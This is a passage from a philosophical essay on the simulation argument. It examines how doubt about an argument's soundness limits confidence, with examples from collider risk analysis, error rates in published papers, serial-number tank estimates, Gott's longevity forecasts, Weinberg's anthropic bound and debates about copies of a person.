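| How the possible mistakes are related | Chance that all six premises are true |
|---|---|
| At most one premise is ever false | 40% |
| The premises are independent | 53% |
| The premises are all true or all false | 90% |

People often get the 53 percent by multiplying the six figures, without mentioning that this assumes the premises are independent. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, regard independence as an extra assumption that logic alone doesn't justify. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its premises make the conclusion probable only when independence is assumed. The six premises about simulations are probably not independent. For instance, someone who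 is too optimistic about technology is likely to overestimate both the available computing power and the number of simulations.

Long arguments are especially vulnerable because small doubts about each premise can add up. If an argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the guaranteed minimum probability that all of them are true is zero. In the lottery paradox, each of a million tickets is almost certain to lose, but the claims that each ticket will lose together entail that no ticket will win, which is false.

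Redundancy can protect a long argument from mistakes. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, because one wrong answer could make that false. But "at least 600 are Democrats" remains true even if 29 of the 629 answers are wrong. Bostrom's estimate of the brain's computing power has a little of this protection, because he reaches it both from the retina and from the number of synapses. If each method has a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance that both are wrong is at most 20 percent, and only 4 percent if their errors are independent.

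The 0.4 in the example is a minimum, not an estimate, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If computers can't be conscious, for example, we might still be biological brains connected to a simulated world. A critic who persuades us to lower each of the six credences to 0.5 reduces the guaranteed minimum to zero, which is compatible with any credence in the conclusion. The critic hasn't given us a reason to disbelieve the simulation hypothesis, so anyone who believed it only because of the argument should return to their earlier credence and not go lower without some further reason.

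### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, take account of the possibility that a claim is true even though the argument for it fails. They write X for the claim and A for the possibility that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, we put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

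Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the analysis would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

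The safety case did have a flaw. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that observers would find their own planet intact even in a universe where such collisions destroyed most planets. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

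Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster *if it was flawed* would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they thought nobody had justified such a low figure. They offered these numbers as an illustration and called for more analysis, without claiming that the collider was dangerous.

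Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate of the probability of disaster, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. This is their reply to the objection that doubt could lower the probability as easily as raise it. They add that doubt lowers extremely high estimates. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument that we are 99.9 percent likely to be simulated would lower that probability.

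### The fallback credence

Suppose an argument makes it 99.9 percent probable that we are simulated if it is sound. We give it an 80 percent chance of being sound, and if it isn't, our credence that we are simulated would be 5 percent. Our overall credence should then be

0.999 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.7992 + 0.01 = 0.8092

or about 81 percent. Adding more simulated people hardly changes this. If they outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one instead of 999 to 1, the result rises only from 80.9 to 81 percent. To be 99 percent confident overall, we would have to be about 99 percent sure that the argument is sound, and few philosophical arguments deserve that.

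The 5 percent is a fallback credence, meaning our credence in the claim if the argument for it fails. The less we trust the argument, the more the fallback matters:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 0.1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 55% |

Two people who agree that the argument has a 10 percent chance of being sound can therefore end up with credences of 10 percent and 55 percent. Studying the argument more closely won't tell them which fallback to use, since the fallback is what they should believe if the argument is unsound. Someone who thinks ignorance doesn't justify a definite fallback will get a range instead. If the fallback could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, an 80 percent chance that the argument is sound gives an overall credence between 80 and almost 100 percent, and a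 10 percent chance gives one between 10 and almost 100 percent.

We can make some progress by asking how the argument might fail. Suppose half of our 20 percent doubt is about whether computers can be conscious, and half is about which observers to count. If computers can't be conscious, we might put the chance of being simulated at 0.1 percent. If we have counted the wrong observers, we might put it at 10 percent. The chance of being simulated if the argument fails is then the average of the two, about 5 percent. But we have to judge both figures without relying on the argument.

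This problem affects Bostrom's own conclusion less, because he claims only that one of three possibilities is true. Someone who already thinks that nearly all civilisations die out early, which is one of the three, may be 90 percent confident of his conclusion even if his argument for it fails. If the argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and would justify 99.9 percent confidence if it were, this person should still be about 98 percent confident of the conclusion.

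### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how common serious mistakes are. Journals retract only about 0.006 percent of biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests they would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong, even though such errors can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

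In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to check 2,500 published papers on AI. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Between 24 and 36 percent of papers, depending on where they appeared, had at least one mistake that might affect how readers interpret or use the results. The researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. The system missed 40 percent of the errors they had planted as a test, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

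These figures give only a rough idea of how often an argument's conclusion fails to follow, because most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found were minor, and a paper can contain a wrong formula and still reach the right answer. Nobody has comparable figures for philosophy. For eight years, the simulation argument's formula contained what Bostrom and Kulczycki call a "mathematical non sequitur". Wehr then found three more errors in their two repairs when he tried to translate them into formal logic. Each time, a version of the three-way conclusion could be rescued, although Wehr thinks the corrected versions are much less impressive.

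### Why checking the arithmetic is not enough

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general background, such as the laws of physics. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations produce a number from the model. They call the argument sound if the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and the calculations are correct.

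Checking the calculations would not have revealed the mistakes in two well-known scientific predictions. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

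For the simulation argument, the theory includes the physics of computing and the claim that computers can be conscious. The model includes the choice of which observers to count. The calculation is little more than a division. Suppose we give the theory a 95 percent chance of being adequate, the model an 85 percent chance if the theory is, and the calculation a 99 percent chance of being correct. Multiplying these gives the argument about an 80 percent chance of being sound. If a computer then proves that the calculation is correct, this rises to 81 percent. If our credence that we are simulated would be 5 percent without a sound argument, the proof raises our overall credence by less than one percentage point.

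Checking calculations can still be worthwhile. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, describes translating a widely cited physics paper from 2006 into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He chose the paper partly because he thought an error unlikely, and found that its main theorem was false. (The error affects only borderline cases, so he doesn't expect it to have much effect on later work.)

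But a computer can only check a proof of the statement we give it. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, give the example of a student who has to show that an object starting from rest under constant acceleration *a* travels *at*²/2 in time *t*. The student could *define* the distance as *at*²/2 and then prove that it equals *at*²/2. Lean would accept the proof, although the student has shown nothing about how objects move. Yin and colleagues say that the step from physical objects to the mathematics that models them is "not something a proof assistant can check, even in principle". Similarly, Wehr corrects the mathematics of the simulation argument and deliberately leaves its philosophical assumptions alone.

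Omissions may be particularly hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. In the seven that they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. That information was in the original papers, but an argument about simulations may be missing a consideration that nobody has ever thought of, just as nobody knew about radioactivity when Kelvin first estimated the Earth's age.

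A better way to reduce the risk is to find another argument that doesn't share the same weaknesses. The physicists who analysed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that even if this was wrong, evidence from existing stars shows they would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers cases where the previous one fails. If two independent arguments each have an 80 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 4 percent. Bostrom's and Thomas's arguments don't support each other like this, because both rely on similar estimates of computing power and on matching credences to proportions, so a mistake in either assumption would weaken both arguments.

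### Is 1 percent too much?

Chalmers told Godfrey-Smith that a 10 percent credence in each of two conditions still leaves 1 percent. The first condition was that conscious simulated people are possible. For the result to be 1 percent, the second figure has to be the chance that unsimulated people will create many of them if such people are possible. A 10 percent credence simply that unsimulated people will create many of them would already cover both conditions, because nobody can create such people unless they are possible.

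The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a similar kind of argument in debates about the far future. People defend a bold claim by giving it a probability of, say, 1 percent, and then show that even 1 percent has large consequences. Thorstad thinks they need substantial new evidence before they can give an implausible claim such a probability. We can invent bold claims without limit, for example that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1 percent, so nearly all such inventions must have a far lower one.

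A defender can reply that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that critics can't treat their own starting point as the default. This reply is fairly strong for Chalmers's first condition. "Computers can be conscious" is a broad claim, unlike the one about carols, and anyone who gives it a probability of one in a million is claiming to be almost certain about how consciousness works. Godfrey-Smith himself calls his biological view of consciousness speculative. Chalmers also offers some evidence, arguing that if doctors gradually replaced a person's neurons with artificial ones that did the same job, the person's experiences would probably not fade, and pointing out that scientists would have good reasons to run simulations.

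None of this shows that the right figure is 10 percent rather than 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and Thorstad's objection becomes more serious as the number of conditions grows. Two conditions at 10 percent each give a combined probability of 1 percent, and six give one in a million. The objection is also more damaging to Thomas, who multiplies a small credence by an enormous number of simulated people, because if no evidence supports the credence, none supports the result. But a critic can make almost any claim look improbable by dividing it into enough conditions and giving each a low probability. Each figure should therefore be the probability of that condition given that all the earlier ones are met, which may be much higher than its probability alone.

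### Confidence that we are not simulated

The same formula limits how sure we can be that we are *not* simulated. If one of the claimed disproofs from logic or physics is sound, the probability that we are simulated is zero. But as Ord and colleagues point out, an argument that something is impossible shows only that, if the argument is sound, the thing is impossible. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a disproof is sound, and who would have a 20 percent credence that we are simulated if it were not, should still have a 1 percent credence that we are simulated.

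Externalists face the same limit. Suppose a woman knows that 999 out of every 1,000 people with experiences like hers are simulated. She is 90 percent confident in a version of externalism that would make her certain that she is not simulated. If that theory is wrong, she should be 99.9 percent confident that she is simulated, so her overall credence that she is simulated should be about 10 percent.

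Credences as low as Schwitzgebel's 0.1 to 1 percent are also sensitive to mistakes. If someone gives each of the six premises a 30 percent chance and multiplies them as if they were independent, she gets about 0.07 percent. But the premises may be closely linked, or she may have overlooked another way in which we could be simulated. If she gives a 5 percent chance to having made some such mistake, and would then put the probability that we are simulated at 25 percent, her overall credence should be about 1.3 percent. To stay below 0.1 percent, she would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that she had made no such mistake.

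## Disagreement over whether such reasoning can be tested

Possible mistakes would matter less if someone could check the answer. One could try to check whether we are simulated, or whether the rule that turns a count of simulated and unsimulated people into a credence is reliable, but success with one wouldn't settle the other. A message from the simulators would show that we are simulated, but not that 99.9 percent had been the right credence beforehand, just as a horse's victory doesn't show that the bookmaker's odds were fair.

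### Looking for signs of a simulation

Bostrom thinks the simulation hypothesis is testable because some observations would make it more or less probable. The simulators could reveal themselves, for instance by bringing us into their world. Other evidence would count indirectly, by changing the probability of the other two possibilities in his argument. If we discovered a hazard that destroys nearly every advanced civilisation, early extinction would become more probable and the simulation hypothesis less so. If humanity came close to being able to run simulations and saw no danger ahead, the reverse would be true.

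Suppose someone gives each of the three possibilities a credence of one third, and thinks such a safe approach is a tenth as likely if nearly all civilisations fail early as it is if either of the other possibilities is true. Observing it would raise her credence that we are simulated from 33 to about 48 percent. However, Bostrom also suggests that simulators might end a simulation when the people inside begin to use too much computing power. If simulators tend to do this early, simulated people would be less likely to reach that point, and the same observation could count against our being simulated.

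Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, proposed a more direct test. Physicists already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together, though only in tiny volumes of space. They do this by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points called a lattice. Beane and colleagues assume that whoever simulates our universe does the same, using a cubic lattice without the refinements that reduce its errors.

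A cubic lattice is not the same in every direction, since its points are closer together along an edge than along a diagonal. Nobody would notice this at low energies, but the lattice spacing limits how much energy a particle can have, and particles near that limit would behave differently depending on their direction. The most energetic particles that physicists observe are cosmic rays, which become rare at around 10²⁰ electronvolts, probably because more energetic ones lose energy in collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang. If a lattice were causing this cut-off instead, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Because particles reach such energies, any such lattice must have a spacing below about 10⁻²⁷ metres, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

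Failing to find the pattern is only weak evidence that we are not in a simulation. With a finer lattice, the collisions would cut off the cosmic rays before the lattice had any visible effect. Beane and colleagues think that probably only the earliest simulations would lack the refinements. Bostrom adds that a uniform lattice for the whole observable universe would waste an enormous amount of computing power, so simulators would probably use some other method.

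Suppose that one simulation in a hundred would produce a visible cubic pattern. Failing to find one would then multiply the odds that we are simulated by about 0.99, lowering a credence of 33.3 percent to 33.1 percent. If an unsimulated universe had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a pattern, finding one would multiply the odds by a thousand and raise the same credence to 99.8 percent. The 1 in 100,000 figure may be too low, though, because space might have a grid-like structure that nobody built.

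Physicists have proposed several other tests. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) review possible traces of other civilisations' technology, including signs that our universe is a simulation. These signs include constants of nature that drift over time, brief violations of conservation laws, and a message hidden in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. They report no detection of any of these, and warn that their review covers speculative proposals as well as mature ones.

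Some proposals treat familiar physics as possible evidence that we are in a simulation. In quantum mechanics, for example, a particle may have no definite state until someone measures it, which resembles a video game that draws only what the player is looking at. But the resemblance supports the simulation hypothesis only if such physics is more likely inside a simulation than outside one. An ancestor simulation would copy the physics of the simulators' own past, so it is hard to see why such physics would be more likely there.

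A decisive test might also be dangerous. Bostrom describes an argument by Preston Greene about simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. If the people in a simulation found clear evidence that they were simulated, their history would no longer resemble an unsimulated one, and the simulators might shut the simulation down. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not carry out such a test, although he doubts that we could design one, since simulators could fake the results. He thinks philosophical arguments are safe, because simulated and unsimulated people can both think of them and would draw the same conclusions. Greene's warning depends on what the simulators want, since simulators studying how people react to the discovery would have no reason to stop.

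### Estimating tank production from serial numbers

We can check how reliable the rule is without finding a simulation. In several other cases, people have reasoned as if their observations were typical of some larger group, and then learned the group's size or what its members were like.

During the Second World War, Allied analysts used the serial numbers on captured and destroyed German tanks to estimate how many Germany was producing. Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and we capture five at random, the highest numbered 100. We did not capture 95 of the tanks numbered below 100, an average of 19 for each tank we captured. We should expect about 19 more above the highest, so we estimate a total of 119.

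After the war, the Allies could compare their estimates of monthly production with German records:

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The estimates from serial numbers were far better, and the analysts had reasons to trust the method before they saw the records. They had found that the gearbox numbers ran in unbroken sequences, and they had no reason to think that a tank's number affected its chance of capture. Either assumption could have been wrong. If Germany had kept its newest tanks away from the front, for example, the estimates would have been too low. But the analysts knew enough about factories and battles to look for such problems.

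### Gott's forecasts

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott tried to make forecasts from a single observation. Assuming only that he was a random intelligent observer, he concluded with 95 percent confidence that our species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

The reasoning applies to anything that has a beginning and an end. If you observe it at a random moment, there is a 95 percent chance that you are in the middle 95 percent of its existence. At the start of that period, 1/40 of its existence is over and 39/40 is still to come, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the end, its future is 1/39 as long as its past. You can therefore be 95 percent confident that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, this means between 5,100 and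 7.8 million more years.

Gott tested the formula on the 44 plays and musicals that were open in New York on the day his paper appeared. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that 40 had closed, all within the predicted limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and lasted another 10, and *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. He also tried the formula on the 313 national leaders in power that day. Its predictions were correct for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of about 94.6 percent, with one case still undecided.

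These results are less impressive than they look, partly because the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one. The physicist Carlton Caves also found a more basic problem, which he describes in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He imagines knocking on the wrong door and finding a woman's fiftieth birthday party. Gott's rule gives her a 50 percent chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.

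Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains why the rule can succeed across a large sample and still fail for this woman. If we choose things at random moments without regard to their ages, about half of them will be in the first half of their existence. This is true of people, plays and governments, and we don't need to know anything about them to say so. But once we know how old something is, we need to know how often things of its kind survive from that age to twice that age:

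chance of reaching age 2*t* = (share that last at least 2*t*) ÷ (share that last at least *t*)

Gott's rule always gives a one-half chance of surviving to twice the current age. That is correct at every age only if the share of survivors halves whenever age doubles, which is plainly not true of people.

Gott's rule, which gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its current age, also fails for dogs. In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of them that it would not live to twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one, so by the rule Gott could expect to make an average of $3,000 from the six bets. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six.

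Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his formula should work for a random dog or for the whole sample. Caves agreed, but pointed out that Gott had repeatedly used the formula for individual things whose ages he knew. In 1969, for example, he gave the eight-year-old Berlin Wall a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, but one successful forecast doesn't justify the method.

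Olum found a better explanation for Gott's success with theatres. He looked up the Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that, among the longer runs, the share of survivors falls at close to the rate Gott's rule requires. A curve he fitted to these runs implies that such a show has about a 62 percent chance of reaching twice its age, close to Gott's 50 percent. The rule does worse with shows that have only just opened, but Gott's sample included few of these. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5 percent chance of closing within another 156 days, whereas 78 percent of such shows in Olum's data did so.

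Caves still thinks Gott's rule is the best available when we can't identify a relevant length of time, such as a normal human lifespan. Gott makes a similar point about humanity, noting that we have no records of how long other intelligent species last. But if such records existed and resembled records of dogs' lifespans, the rule would be badly wrong, and we have no way to find out whether they would.

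### Weinberg and the cosmological constant

In 1987, the physicist Steven Weinberg used our existence as observers to reason about the cosmological constant, which we can think of as the energy of empty space. A large positive value would make space expand too fast for matter to gather into galaxies. Simple theoretical estimates of this energy were about 10¹²⁰ times too large to fit observations, and many physicists expected its true value to be exactly zero.

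Weinberg considered that the constant might vary from one region of the universe to another. Observers would then exist only in regions where galaxies can form. He calculated from the most distant quasars then known that the energy of empty space could be at most about 550 times the present average density of matter. In 1998, two teams studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which implies that the constant is positive. The measured energy is a little more than twice the density of matter, or about 1/250 of Weinberg's limit.

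The limit holds whether or not we are typical, because galaxies exist and the constant must be small enough to allow them, even if ours is the only universe. We need to assume we are typical only to expect that the constant is not *very* far below the limit. If all values in the permitted range are about equally common, most observers will find one that is not tiny compared with the limit. In 1998, Weinberg and the astronomers Hugo Martel and Paul Shapiro estimated that between 5 and 12 percent of observers would find a value as low as the measured one, which would make us only slightly unusual.

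Weinberg had good independent grounds for the limit, from the physics of how gravity forms galaxies. His grounds for treating us as typical were weaker. He argued that any smooth distribution would be nearly even across the permitted range, because that range is so small compared with the values that theory suggests. The measurement supports his reasoning, but nobody has observed a region where the constant is different, so it does not show that we are a sample from many such regions.

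### Does the success carry over?

These cases are good evidence that we can sometimes learn something by treating our own position as typical. They give less support to the bland indifference principle, because the sampling assumptions that worked best relied on knowledge of how the observations came about, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how we came to be the particular observers we are. The analysts knew how factories numbered tanks. Gott knew that the date of his paper had nothing to do with the theatre, and he says he would not use his formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin.

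The dog example illustrates a danger for the simulation argument, which is that a rule can give the right proportion of correct answers across a whole group and still mislead members who know something relevant about themselves. Bostrom's betting argument has this limit because it is about how a whole group would do if everyone in it made the same guess. Bostrom and Weatherson disagree about whether our evidence is like a dog's age, which changes the forecast, or like its name, which doesn't. We can check whether age matters by comparing old dogs with young ones, but to check whether our evidence matters, someone would have to see both simulated and unsimulated people from outside and count how many of each have that evidence.

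Collecting more groups wouldn't test the principle either. Whenever 90 percent of a group have some property and everyone in the group guesses that they have it, 90 percent of them are right. No experiment could turn out differently. Critics such as Norton and Adlam accept this, but they deny that the proportion determines how confident an individual should be.

Even when we can imagine repeating the draw, the results may not apply to the original case. In Olum's example of God's coin toss, heads meant ten people and tails meant a thousand. Someone with a room number of 10 or lower who used self-sampling alone would be 99 percent confident of heads. Suppose God instead tosses the coin 1,000 times and creates a separate group after each toss. About 500 groups will be small and 500 large, and each will include ten people whose numbers are 10 or lower. Someone with such a number should then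 be only 50 percent confident that her own group's toss landed heads.

The philosopher John Leslie, a leading defender of the doomsday argument, accepts this difference. He thinks that in cases like this we shouldn't estimate probabilities by asking which bets would pay best over endless repetitions. Olum thinks a method must be faulty if its odds differ so much from those a gambler should use. If Leslie is right, a long series of trials can't tell us what to believe about a single one. We have only one universe to observe, so we could never check his answer for our own case.

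### Which copy will I be?

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a reason to think that no experiment could ever test some of these probabilities. Their paper is an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out exactly where they differ. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen believes that the physical world is fundamental, while the physicist Markus Müller thinks that first-person states are fundamental and the physical world emerges from them.

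Suppose someone will scan you while you sleep and run many slightly different copies of you in a simulation. You might wonder how likely you are to wake up as one of these copies, and which one you would be. An outside observer will see one person before the procedure and many afterwards. She could predict all of this in advance, and she would see the same thing whatever probability you gave to becoming a particular copy. So people can't test that probability with an experiment whose result they could all check. More advanced physics wouldn't help if it still described the situation only from the outside.

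Repeating the experiment makes no difference. Suppose researchers duplicate Alice, show a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other, and then do the same to every copy, for ten rounds in total. There are now 1,024 copies, one for each possible sequence of ten digits. Alice should have expected to see about five 1s if she had an even chance of becoming the copy who sees a 1 in each round, and about nine if that chance was 90 percent. Of the copies, 252 have seen exactly five 1s and ten have seen exactly nine. Both groups exist whichever figure is correct, and their records will lead them to different conclusions about which one it is.

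McQueen and Müller disagree about what follows. Müller thinks "What will happen to me next?" is still a meaningful question with an objective, though private, answer. In his theory, algorithmic idealism, your next experience is more probable if a short computer program could produce it as a continuation of your earlier ones. On this view, counting copies is the wrong method, and an ordinary morning is much more probable than suddenly disintegrating in empty space, even if most brains with your memories are Boltzmann brains.

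McQueen objects that Müller's theory doesn't explain what its probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is a separate thing that moves from one state to the next, then when researchers duplicate Alice, her self can go to only one copy. The other would have no self, and nobody could tell which copy that was. If a self is just a series of connected states, something has to connect them. McQueen thinks this requires a physical world in which the states occur, and the theory does not start with one.

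Müller replies that physicists also disagree about what the probabilities in quantum theory mean, yet use them successfully. He rejects the idea that a self jumps into one copy, and says that all the copies are equally conscious. But he accepts that his theory differs from quantum theory in an important way, because physicists can compare quantum probabilities with the results of many identical experiments that anyone can check, and in general nobody can do this with private experiments. He agrees that he needs to explain his probabilities more clearly. His theory also predicts that we will probably find ourselves in a simple, orderly world, which he counts as evidence for it. This support is fairly weak, since people who believe in an ordinary physical world expect the same thing.

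The simulation argument is about who we are now, not which copy we will become. If we are simulated, our simulators would know it, so the fact is not private. But the credence that the bland indifference principle recommends is as hard to test as Alice's. If there are 999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, an outsider would see the same people whether the right credence for each was 99.9 percent or 50 percent.

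### Does it need a decisive test?

Bostrom doubts that any simple experiment in the near future could reveal which of his three possibilities is true. But he points out that most theoretical science is untestable in that sense, so he doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss a theory.

This is a good defence of the simulation hypothesis, but a weaker one of Bostrom's argument. Scientific theories usually make some observations improbable, even if no single experiment can settle whether they are true. A cosmological constant a million times smaller than the measured value would have seriously undermined Weinberg's explanation. But Bostrom's three-way conclusion is compatible with almost anything that could happen to us. Humanity might die out, lose interest in simulations, or run billions of them, and in the last case he would say that we are almost certainly simulated ourselves.

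That is not a flaw in a claim meant to cover all the possibilities, but support for the claim has to come from its premises. Researchers can test some of these premises in ordinary ways, for example by working out how much computing power it takes to reproduce what a piece of brain does. But we couldn't learn from such tests whether our credence that we are simulated should match the proportion of people who are.
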